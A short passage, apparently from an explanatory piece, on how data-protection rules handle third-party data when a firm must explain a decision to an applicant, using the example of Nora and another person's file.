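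It did address a problem every firm faces when it cites a real person. If a company believes that the required information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Aron's file is clearly another person's data. A count of matching files and an estimate of their error rate would usually reveal much less about him and give Nora a better basis for challenging the decision than his CV would.
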